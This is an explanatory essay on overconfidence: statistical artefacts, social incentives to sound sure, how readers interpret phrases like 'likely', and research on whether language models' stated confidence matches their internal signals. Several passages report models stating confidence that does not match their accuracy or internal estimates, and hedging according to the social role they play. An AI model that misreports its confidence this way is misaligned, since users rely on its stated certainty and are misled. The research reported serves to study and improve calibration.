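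A study can rule out the sorting explanation by fixing the difficulty in advance and calculating the chances of success instead of counting successes, as LifeEval does. Misleading evidence doesn't explain overconfidence there well either. A one-year margin covers three ages, and three ages could contain 34% of deaths only if nearly everyone died within about nine years of each other. Anyone who knows roughly how long people live can see that this is wrong for most starting ages. The same test would work on people.

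### Noise in the reports

In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued that random error in people's reports can by itself make sound judgement look overconfident.

Suppose a person's credence is 70% on every question and 70% of the answers are right, but the person reports 60%, 70% or 80% at random. Then 70% of the answers are right at each reported level, so the person looks overconfident on answers marked 80% and underconfident on those marked 60%. The average report is still 70%, so this noise distorts the calibration curve without creating overconfidence on average.

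Confidence in the chosen answer to a two-choice question can only run from 50% to 100%, and because of these limits, unbiased random error can produce a hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Suppose the evidence on a hard question justifies 55% confidence in the likelier answer, and random error raises or lowers that by 10 points before the person answers. Half the time, the person feels 65% sure of the likelier answer and picks it. The other half, the person feels only 45% sure of it, so they pick the other answer with 55% confidence and are right 45% of the time. Average confidence is 60%, but accuracy is 50%. On an easy question where 95% confidence is justified, the same errors produce reports of 85% or, because the scale stops there, 100%. The average report is 92.5%, which is too low.

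Researchers can estimate how much of a gap is noise by asking each question twice, grouping the answers by the first report, and averaging the second reports in each group. In the 70% example, answers first marked 80% would average 70% the second time, matching their accuracy, so noise would account for the whole gap. If the second reports still averaged about 80%, the overconfidence would be stable. Language models are easy to test this way because they can answer again in a new conversation with no memory of the first. People need a delay long enough to forget what they said.

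Noise can't plausibly explain the LifeEval result. Bell-shaped errors would need a standard deviation of more than 90 points to raise a true average of 9.6% to the reported 34.2%, with confidence cut off at 0% and 100%. A model that fails to lower its confidence when the margin shrinks is making a systematic error.

Prasad and Nguyen also ran debates that rule out both explanations. They had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable, so the justified credence was 50%. Random errors cancel out at the middle of the scale, and nobody sorted the debates by result. The models' average confidence still began at 64.1% and ended at 75.2%. When the instructions stated that the chance of winning was 50%, it began at 50% and rose to 57.1%. These numbers may not show overconfidence, because the instructions told the models to think of them as bets in dollars,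 and a sensible stake is not the same as a probability. Otherwise, the models either misjudged their chances or had learned to express more confidence than their internal signals supported.

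## What a speaker gains and loses by sounding sure

Someone who expresses more confidence than they have may be responding to their audience. If listeners trust, hire and promote people who sound sure, then saying "about 60%" puts a speaker at a disadvantage, even when 60% is right. Psychologists have found that listeners tend to favour confident speakers. This advantage can vanish or reverse when a confident claim turns out to be wrong, and it depends on how the more cautious speaker words their doubt.

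### Why listeners favour confident speakers

Suppose two people estimate how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. One says "140 to 150" and the other says "50 to 300". The right number is 159, so only the wide range contains it. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates like these. Their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) reports that 90% of respondents preferred the narrow range for the UN question, even though the researchers had told them the right number.

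Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but gives the listener less information. Informativeness is also rewarded sooner, because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but often learns much later whether it was accurate.

The respondents' preference was not necessarily a mistake, because a narrow range that just misses can be a better answer than a very wide one that is correct. One standard proper scoring rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which it misses, and lower scores are better. The narrow range has a width of 10 and misses by 9, so it scores 10 + 180 = 190, while the wide range contains the answer and scores only its width, 250. For 95% ranges the multiplier is 40, which raises the narrow range's score to 370 and makes the wide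 range the better answer.

Speakers seem to choose their ranges with this trade-off in mind. In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of students. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, the second gave ranges they were 95% sure of, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The ranges were about equally wide in all three groups and contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. To be right 95% of the time, a typical student in the second group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. The widths were still informative, because students gave wider ranges on questions where their errors were larger. A listener who takes "1920 to 1930" to mean "around then, give or take a decade or two" will seldom be badly misled, but one who treats the range as 95% certain will be wrong more often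 than right.

Mandelkern and a co-author argue in a blog post that people who give narrow ranges may be reasonably trading accuracy for informativeness, and so may not be irrationally confident. This can't explain all overconfidence, because the people in Dorst's city study were also overconfident, and stating a lower percentage would not have made their choice of city any vaguer.

Listeners also treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which Price and Stone (2004) call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, they had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that adviser knew more and, in the experiment that tested this, had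 been right more often about which way the stocks would move.

The heuristic works well among calibrated advisers who answer the same questions, because the one with the more extreme probabilities knows more. But an adviser can also seem to know more by exaggerating. If two advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise, one with 70% confidence and the other with 95%, they will be right equally often, but a listener who uses the heuristic will think the second is better.

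Confidence can also raise a person's standing in a group. In a study published in 2012 by Cameron Anderson and colleagues, business students marked the historical names they recognised on a list that included invented ones. Students who claimed to recognise more of the invented names had higher status in their project groups by the end of the term. The study measured overconfidence as an exaggerated view of one's own knowledge, so the result may not apply to people who give ranges for their estimates that are too narrow.

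Competition adds to the pressure to sound sure. In 2011, Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore published experiments in which advisers competed to sell their estimates, and clients could see how confident each adviser was before buying. Clients favoured confident advisers and did not penalise their errors enough to offset that advantage.

### What happens when a confident error comes to light

A confident speaker has more credibility to lose if the listener discovers an error. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses, and the confident ones seemed more credible at first. When part of the testimony turned out to be wrong, witnesses who had been sure of that part lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it, and could end up seeming less credible. The listeners were judging whether each witness knew when to be sure, which is close to judging calibration.

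Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in 2013 that what a speaker gains or loses by sounding sure depends on what listeners know. When people could see how accurate advisers had been, they gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less willing to pay for the track record of a more confident adviser, so they were less likely to discover that adviser's errors.

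The way a speaker expresses doubt matters too. In studies published in 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons asked people to predict uncertain events after receiving advice. People thought less of advisers who began with "I'm not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to choose the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who gave certain advice. An adviser can therefore say "there's a 60% chance of rain" with full assurance, because the doubt is about the weather, not the adviser's competence.

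This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's result, but both advisers in that study gave probabilities. Listeners can accept advice given as probabilities and still prefer the adviser whose probabilities are more extreme. Calibrated speakers don't have to sound hesitant, but they may still lose clients to competitors who exaggerate.

### An illustrative payoff model

A small model, which is only an illustration, shows when exaggeration pays. Suppose a speaker gains $g$ by sounding sure, compared with hedging. The claim is right with probability $p$. Listeners check it with probability $v$, and if they find a confident error, the speaker loses $L$. The expected loss is $v(1-p)L$, so sounding sure pays when

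$$g>v(1-p)L.$$

With $p=0.7$, $g=1$ and $L=10$, the expected loss is $3v$. Sounding sure therefore benefits the speaker on average when listeners check less than a third of the time, even though the loss from a discovered error is ten times the gain.

The inequality also determines how much listeners can learn from a confident tone. When $v$ is above zero, rearranging it gives

$$p>1-\frac{g}{vL}.$$

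If listeners check every claim, a speaker benefits from sounding sure only when the chance of being right is above 90%, so a confident tone is a useful signal. If they check a fifth of claims, the threshold falls to 50%. If they check a tenth or less, the speaker benefits from sounding sure about almost anything, and listeners learn nothing from the tone.

Sah and colleagues' results suggest that the rate of checking depends on the speaker's tone, a dependence the model leaves out. If listeners checked a hesitant speaker 40% of the time but a confident one only 25%, a confident claim with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected loss of 0.75, less than the gain of 1. At the 40% rate, the expected loss would be 1.2, and sounding sure would not be worthwhile. Delay also makes sounding sure more attractive. A speaker who gives future losses half the weight of immediate gains will find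 it worthwhile to sound sure about the same claim as long as listeners check less than two-thirds of the time.

The model also leaves out the extra credit a speaker might get when listeners check a confident claim and find it right, which would make sounding sure the better choice more often. It allows only two options, "sure" or a hedge, so unlike the Brier score, it gives the speaker no reason to report an exact credence.

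### Whether punishment reduces overconfidence

If people simply followed these incentives, clients could stop overconfident advice by punishing it. Van Zant tested this in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* with 216 online workers. They saw twelve months of prices for each of ten stocks, predicted whether the next month's price would be above a reference value, and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Half did this privately. The others acted as advisers, and a client supposedly saw their confidence before deciding whether to buy the prediction. Each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle.

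The client was really an algorithm, which Van Zant based on the choices of 101 people who had played that role. In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of a sale by 5%. In later rounds, confidence made no difference after a correct prediction, but after a wrong one each extra point lowered the odds of the next sale by 5%. In the payoff model's terms, $g$ was zero after the first round and the client checked every claim, so advisers should have become more cautious.

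Advisers stayed more overconfident than the private group by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was still there in the tenth round. The private group became somewhat less overconfident after a wrong prediction, while advisers did not, though the evidence for that contrast is weaker.

Punishment may still have reduced the advisers' overconfidence without bringing it down to the level of private decision-makers, because Van Zant compared punished advisers only with that private group and not with unpunished advisers. The advisers also had only ten rounds to learn from a client whose decisions were partly random. It is uncertain whether the advisers who had the clearest link between overconfidence and lost sales remained more overconfident than the private group.

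Van Zant's later experiments suggest that the extra confidence was deliberate. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than they privately felt when they knew others would assess their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent. Across both groups, average confidence was 81%, but only 53% of the predictions were right. Most of that 28-point gap was there even when people had no audience, so the desire to impress clients explains only a small part of it.

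### How people judge a language model's confidence

Chatbot users are in much the same position as clients, and they usually have only the text of the answer to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its text. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o, and recorded the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer being right. They showed people the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

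On the multiple-choice questions, people thought the models were more accurate than they were, partly because the researchers had included more doubtful answers than the full test would have produced, which participants couldn't have known. The choice of questions doesn't explain the difference in resolution. On the measure that Cash and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the models' internal signals scored 0.75 to 0.78 and people's ratings only about 0.60. The models' explanations conveyed little of the information in those signals about which answers to doubt.

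Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of what followed. People were most confident when they saw long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the phrase. Resolution was slightly better without an explanation than with a long one (0.57 versus 0.54), but that difference could be due to chance.

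The phrases affected people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the ratings for which the phrase happened to match the model's internal signal, people's confidence had better calibration and resolution. But the hedges didn't help people choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they rejected the model's answer, they did slightly worse than the model. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or decide not to act on it.

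In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested visible confidence indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, physics, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

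High-confidence indicators raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. People also rated correct answers about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

When Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right, differences in trust between the types of indicator disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, with the largest drop when the wrong answer had come with a high-confidence indicator. This resembles Tenney and colleagues' result for witnesses, except that the chatbot had made only one statement. Outside an experiment, users have to find errors themselves. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, only 14 said they always verified answers.

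People also disagreed about what the indicators meant. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked. Someone who reads "85%" that way may skip a check they should have made, even if the number is perfectly calibrated.

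The effects of displayed confidence may be small because participants had nothing at stake and saw only one answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similarly small effect. People's confidence in their own decisions was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high.

Effects are much larger when people have to decide whether to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

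In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and had an average confidence of 29.6. Those with access to AI got 10% right and had an average confidence of 75.9. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, people asked for advice less often, but they got 17% right with AI available and 33% without it. Answering under these terms pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%, yet people with AI declined to answer only 2% of the time. They lost about six cents per question on average, while people without AI lost at most three. In a later experiment, advice that appeared automatically reduced "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1% when there were no payments.

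Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the advice would be wrong, so these numbers don't describe the usual effect of AI advice. Some newer models they tried got many of the questions right. When a model is usually right, following its advice and feeling more confident can both be reasonable. The experiments show that people did not notice when the advice was unreliable, even though they could decline to answer and sometimes had money at stake.

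AI advice can also lower people's confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which people became less confident in their own judgement when advice labelled as coming from AI disagreed with it. Confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. In the film experiments, many people probably had no firm answer of their own for the AI to contradict.

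Users' reactions also matter because developers use people's preferences between answers to train chatbots.

### Whether overconfidence is a form of deceit

If exaggerated confidence leads other people to believe things they shouldn't, it may be a moral fault as well as an error. Some people argue it is a form of deceit. Listeners respond to confidence even when it is unrelated to the truth, and false beliefs lead to worse decisions, so an overconfident speaker harms them.

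The charge of deceit is strongest against people who misreport how confident they are, such as the advisers in Van Zant's study who deliberately exaggerated to look competent. Someone who is sincerely 95% confident in a false claim may be careless, but isn't deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense. Most of the overconfidence in Van Zant's stock predictions was also present in private, so most of it wasn't deceit.

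Exaggerated confidence misleads listeners unless they discount it by the right amount. In a company where everybody says "certain" to mean "about 80%", and everybody knows this, the word misleads nobody. A newcomer who says "80%" might even mislead colleagues, who could take it to mean 60%. But Price and Stone's students did not discount the overconfident adviser enough. A speaker's track record would let listeners learn how often that person is right when they say "80%".

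Another worry is that a norm against overconfidence would in practice punish confidence. Experts who can't easily explain their grounds might stay silent, and people might stop proposing bold ideas. The worry is reasonable, because a single bold claim can't show that the speaker is miscalibrated, even if it turns out to be wrong. A fair version of the norm would require judging people on many claims, or on whether they stated a probability they didn't believe.

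Defenders of visible certainty also argue that it helps projects succeed, because a founder who seems sure of success may attract investors and staff. The usual reply is that people can be decisive without making a false forecast. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of returning twenty times its cost and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns four times its cost, so a founder who can afford to lose the money can say they are certain the project is worth trying while admitting that it will probably fail.

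The reply also works in some cases where success depends on other people's confidence. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success if a particular engineer joins and 10% otherwise, and the engineer will join anything with at least a 50% chance. The founder can truthfully say, "We have a 60% chance if you join." If the engineer would join only at 80%, however, an honest forecast won't be enough. Claiming 80% would make the project more likely to succeed, but only by deceiving the engineer into taking a risk they would otherwise refuse.

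The reply is harder to test when founders must convince themselves. Some people may be unable to work wholeheartedly on something they expect to fail. Many successful founders and researchers seem to have been more confident than their evidence justified, but so were many who failed. Examples of success therefore can't show that the extra confidence helped.

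## How a belief becomes a stated number or a hedge

A calibrated credence can still mislead people if the words that express it suggest a different number. Suppose a doctor correctly judges that a treatment has a 75% chance of working, and sincerely says that it will "probably" work. One patient takes this to mean 90% and another takes it to mean 55%. Using these numbers as forecasts, instead of 75%, would add 0.0225 (0.15 squared) to the first patient's expected Brier score and 0.04 (0.2 squared) to the second's.

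Language models can lose information at the same step, between their internal signals and the text that users see.

### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951, American intelligence officers issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%. The official and his colleagues had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

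Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a fixed scale. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. They wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the scale gave language a false precision and that many readers would ignore it. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In a CIA survey, the most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, and only about half of each group gave an answer within ten points of their group's figure.

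The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers sentences based on that report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%.

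Most misreadings were too close to 50%. Among volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading was 86% for "very likely" and 33% for "very unlikely". About half of these volunteers could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, but it helped them only a little. The researchers had reworded some sentences in a confusing way, for example to say that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. That probably explains little of the error, since readings did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase.

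### What adding numbers changes

Budescu and colleagues also tried printing a range of probabilities, consistent with the IPCC's definitions, next to each phrase. This reduced the share of best guesses that fell outside those definitions from 53%, but still left it at 41%. Some people may have reported their own opinion of the claim rather than what they thought the phrase meant, although their attitudes to climate change had no consistent relationship with how they interpreted the phrases.

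In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers produced better agreement with the intended meaning than words did, and adding words to the numbers did not improve it further.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which speakers tended to prefer to express uncertainty in words, while listeners tended to prefer numbers. Words are quicker and don't suggest more precision than the speaker has, but they also let speakers slant the message. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports one experiment in which people described probabilities to strangers online, and another in which researchers described the size of economic effects to policymakers. It found that senders used language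 strategically to persuade.

A precise number can be ambiguous if readers don't know what it measures. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics. Frequentist probabilities are long-run frequencies, while Bayesian probabilities are credences updated on evidence. Dethier concludes that the IPCC's likelihood phrases express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method that produces suitable scores. If so, reading "above 90%" as the panel's credence assumes more than the calculation supports.

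### What a hedge does to an assertion

Most claims, such as "The train leaves at six," come without a number or a probability phrase. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. This rule would explain why it is odd to say, "The train leaves at six, but I don't know that it does," and why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge.

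High credence is not enough to satisfy Williamson's rule. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. After the draw, but before hearing the result, they should have a credence of 99.9999% that their ticket lost. It still seems wrong for them to say flatly, "My ticket lost." Yet they may properly state a departure time they read on a timetable, even though timetables are wrong more than once in a million times.

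The rule can seem too strict. If the timetable was out of date, the speaker asserted something false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson answers that the speaker broke the rule but had a good excuse. Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst argue that assertion requires much less than knowledge. For example, when asked who will win a race, people name a horse without claiming to know. A defender of Williamson can reply that the question invites a guess, so listeners take the answer as a guess.

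This dispute affects what counts as overconfidence. Suppose 95 of a speaker's 100 flat assertions are true. On Williamson's view, at least five of the assertions broke the rule, while on a weaker view perhaps none did. Whether the speaker was miscalibrated depends on how much confidence a flat assertion expresses.

Philosophers had mostly considered unqualified sentences, so Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk extended the discussion to hedges in "Hedged Assertion" (2020). On their account, a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing, and a hedge weakens that commitment. "The train leaves at six, I think" still offers six o'clock as the departure time but doesn't imply that the speaker knows it, which is why adding "but I don't know" sounds normal. The account doesn't explain how much confidence a hedge expresses, and "I think" is compatible with a credence of 60% or 95%.

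People sometimes say "I think" to be polite rather than to express doubt. A theatregoer who has checked their ticket and is certain may still tell a stranger, "I think you're in my seat," because a flat statement would sound rude. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people hedge more with someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher. Listeners seem to allow for tact. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. They may have assumed that the speaker was softening bad news.

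### Ways of reading a model's confidence

Chatbots can be wrong without expressing any doubt. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, used hedges such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Researchers can check whether a model has any internal signal of its errors by examining its token probabilities, repeated answers or activations, as well as by asking it directly.

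A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is a natural measure of confidence. Confidence in a longer answer is harder to measure, because the probability is divided among different wordings. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "It's Paris" 40%, its total probability for Paris is at least 90%, which is higher than either number alone. Token probabilities can also be misleading after a long calculation. The last line may be almost certain given the preceding lines, even if one of them contains a mistake.

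Researchers can get around the wording problem by asking the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If a share $p_c$ of the answers has meaning $c$, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

measures how much they disagree. Ten answers of "Paris" give an entropy of 0, while five of "Paris" and five of "Lyon" give 0.69. This takes more computation, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

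A probe reads the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that it computes as it processes text. Researchers collect the activations $h$ for many questions, check which answers were right, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat c=w\cdot h+b$$

predicts the chance of being right. They then test the formula on new questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with a resolution of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was close to the chance level of 0.5. These results show that the activations contain useful information. They don't show that the model uses it, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers.

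Asking a model to rate its confidence is the only one of these methods that works with any chatbot in a single reply. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that early models mostly gave ratings in multiples of five between 80% and 100%. People write about confidence in much the same way, so the models may have been imitating their training text.

### When a model forms the confidence it states

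A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could work it out while answering and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second possibility, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

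The researchers first took the difference between activations from high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it to the model's activations. Adding it at the line break changed the rating, but adding it one token later had no effect. They then copied activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed.

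They also stopped the final token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When they stopped it from drawing on the line break, up to 21% changed. Together, the experiments suggest that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it later. Similar experiments on two other models, one of which reasons at length before answering, gave evidence for the same storage position.

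Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while a set of measures based on token probabilities explained only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer, not just how readily the model produced it. But Gemma's stated confidence was no more accurate than the average token probability of its answers, with a resolution of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

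### Accuracy and stated confidence as directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked why a model's confidence rating can be wrong when its activations contain a good estimate. They studied versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards. The detailed measurements below come from Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

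Researchers had the model solve each problem 50 times and recorded how often it was right. A probe on the activations from just before the model began its answer predicted this accuracy with a correlation of 0.80. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to rate its chance of success without solving the problem, and they trained a second probe to predict that rating.

The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. The angle between two directions $u$ and $v$ has the cosine

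$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations at each layer, or stage of processing, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The two directions were therefore almost as unrelated as if someone had picked them at random.

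Miao and Ungar conclude that the model fails to read out an estimate it already has. The right angle between the probes' directions doesn't prove this on its own. If a model had just two activations that were always equal, a probe that read the first and a probe that read the second would have directions at right angles but always give the same result. The poor calibration of the ratings is better evidence that something goes wrong between the estimate and the report.

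Miao and Ungar then compared the two directions under different prompts. This time they defined the confidence direction as the average activation for high ratings minus the average for low ratings, and defined the accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only rated its chances of solving the problem, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. When a single prompt asked it to both rate its chances and solve the problem, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

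They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for competence. Their set-up doesn't fit that explanation well, because the joint prompt called for the rating before the solution, and they describe taking activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A written solution therefore can't have caused the reversal, but the prospect of having to solve the problem or the different wording of the prompt may have.

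Finally, Miao and Ungar corrected the ratings. They used eleven instructions to make the models express more or less confidence, and calculated the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations changed the ratings predictably. For example, they could move Mistral's average confidence on mathematics problems anywhere from 23% to 99%. For each new question, they used the accuracy probe to choose a target rating, then applied the amount of steering that would, on average, produce that rating.

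| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4-fold |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but the table shows a range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. The method needs a probe trained on questions with known answers, and each final rating was the average of 50 steered ones. Displaying the probe's estimate directly would be much easier, but their main comparison doesn't include that option. The experiment does show that the models contained better information than their ratings conveyed.

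Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a genuine evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely unrelated to accuracy. Both may be right about what they measured. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma, a larger model, rate an existing answer, and Miao and Ungar had smaller models predict whether they could solve a problem before attempting it.

### How closely stated and internal confidence agree

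*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. The average correlation between the two measures across individual questions was 0.135. At that level, one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

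When the researchers averaged the measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. Much of that came from instruction-tuned models scoring higher on both measures than base models, which have not had that training. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero. A difference between kinds of model doesn't help a user decide which answer to check.

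This is partly because many of the models, like respondent C, gave most answers similarly high ratings. Token probabilities can be wrong too, so a disagreement between the two measures doesn't show which is wrong. Comparing stated confidence with whether the answers were correct avoids this problem. By that comparison, the instruction-tuned models had an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models.

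Criticism, praise and irrelevant text before the question each raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its relationship with token probabilities. Telling the models to base their rating on those probabilities made no significant difference.

Poorly calibrated ratings can still be useful for comparing answers. Zhang and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer each question 16 times. The most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer in proportion to its confidence rating raised accuracy to 78.3%. With only three confidence levels, "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain", accuracy was 75.3%, perhaps because finer ratings preserve more information.

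### Whether models use hedges consistently

A model might use "probably" for a different level of confidence than most people do, but use it consistently. Users could then learn what the word indicates. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

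One measure of a model's internal confidence in a sentence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. If 8 of 10 new answers don't contradict the sentence, the model's confidence in it is 80%. The meaning of a hedge, for a particular model and set of questions, is the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it. If a model's sentences with "probably" average 80% on history questions but 50% on physics questions, a user who learned the word's meaning from the history answers would trust the physics answers too much.

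Each hedge expressed a fairly stable level of confidence within one set of questions. GPT-5's average confidence for a hedge in one half of the data predicted its confidence in new sentences with an average error of 11 points. When Liu and Cohan applied these averages to a different set of questions, the error rose to 26 points. Predictions were worse across sets than within them for all 13 models. Human readers similarly take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

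Most of the models that Liu and Cohan rechecked also made little distinction between one hedge and another, so whether these models hedge is more informative than which hedge they choose. Liu and Cohan had first counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options, and most models ranked the options in roughly the same order across sets of questions. When they left that option out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, was an exception and stayed at about 0.78.

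Social context affects how models hedge, even when the questions are the same. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models 250 trivia questions and told them to play roles such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. Models playing a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration varied widely between roles. The models had apparently learned the human habit of hedging out of deference, which makes their hedges harder to interpret.

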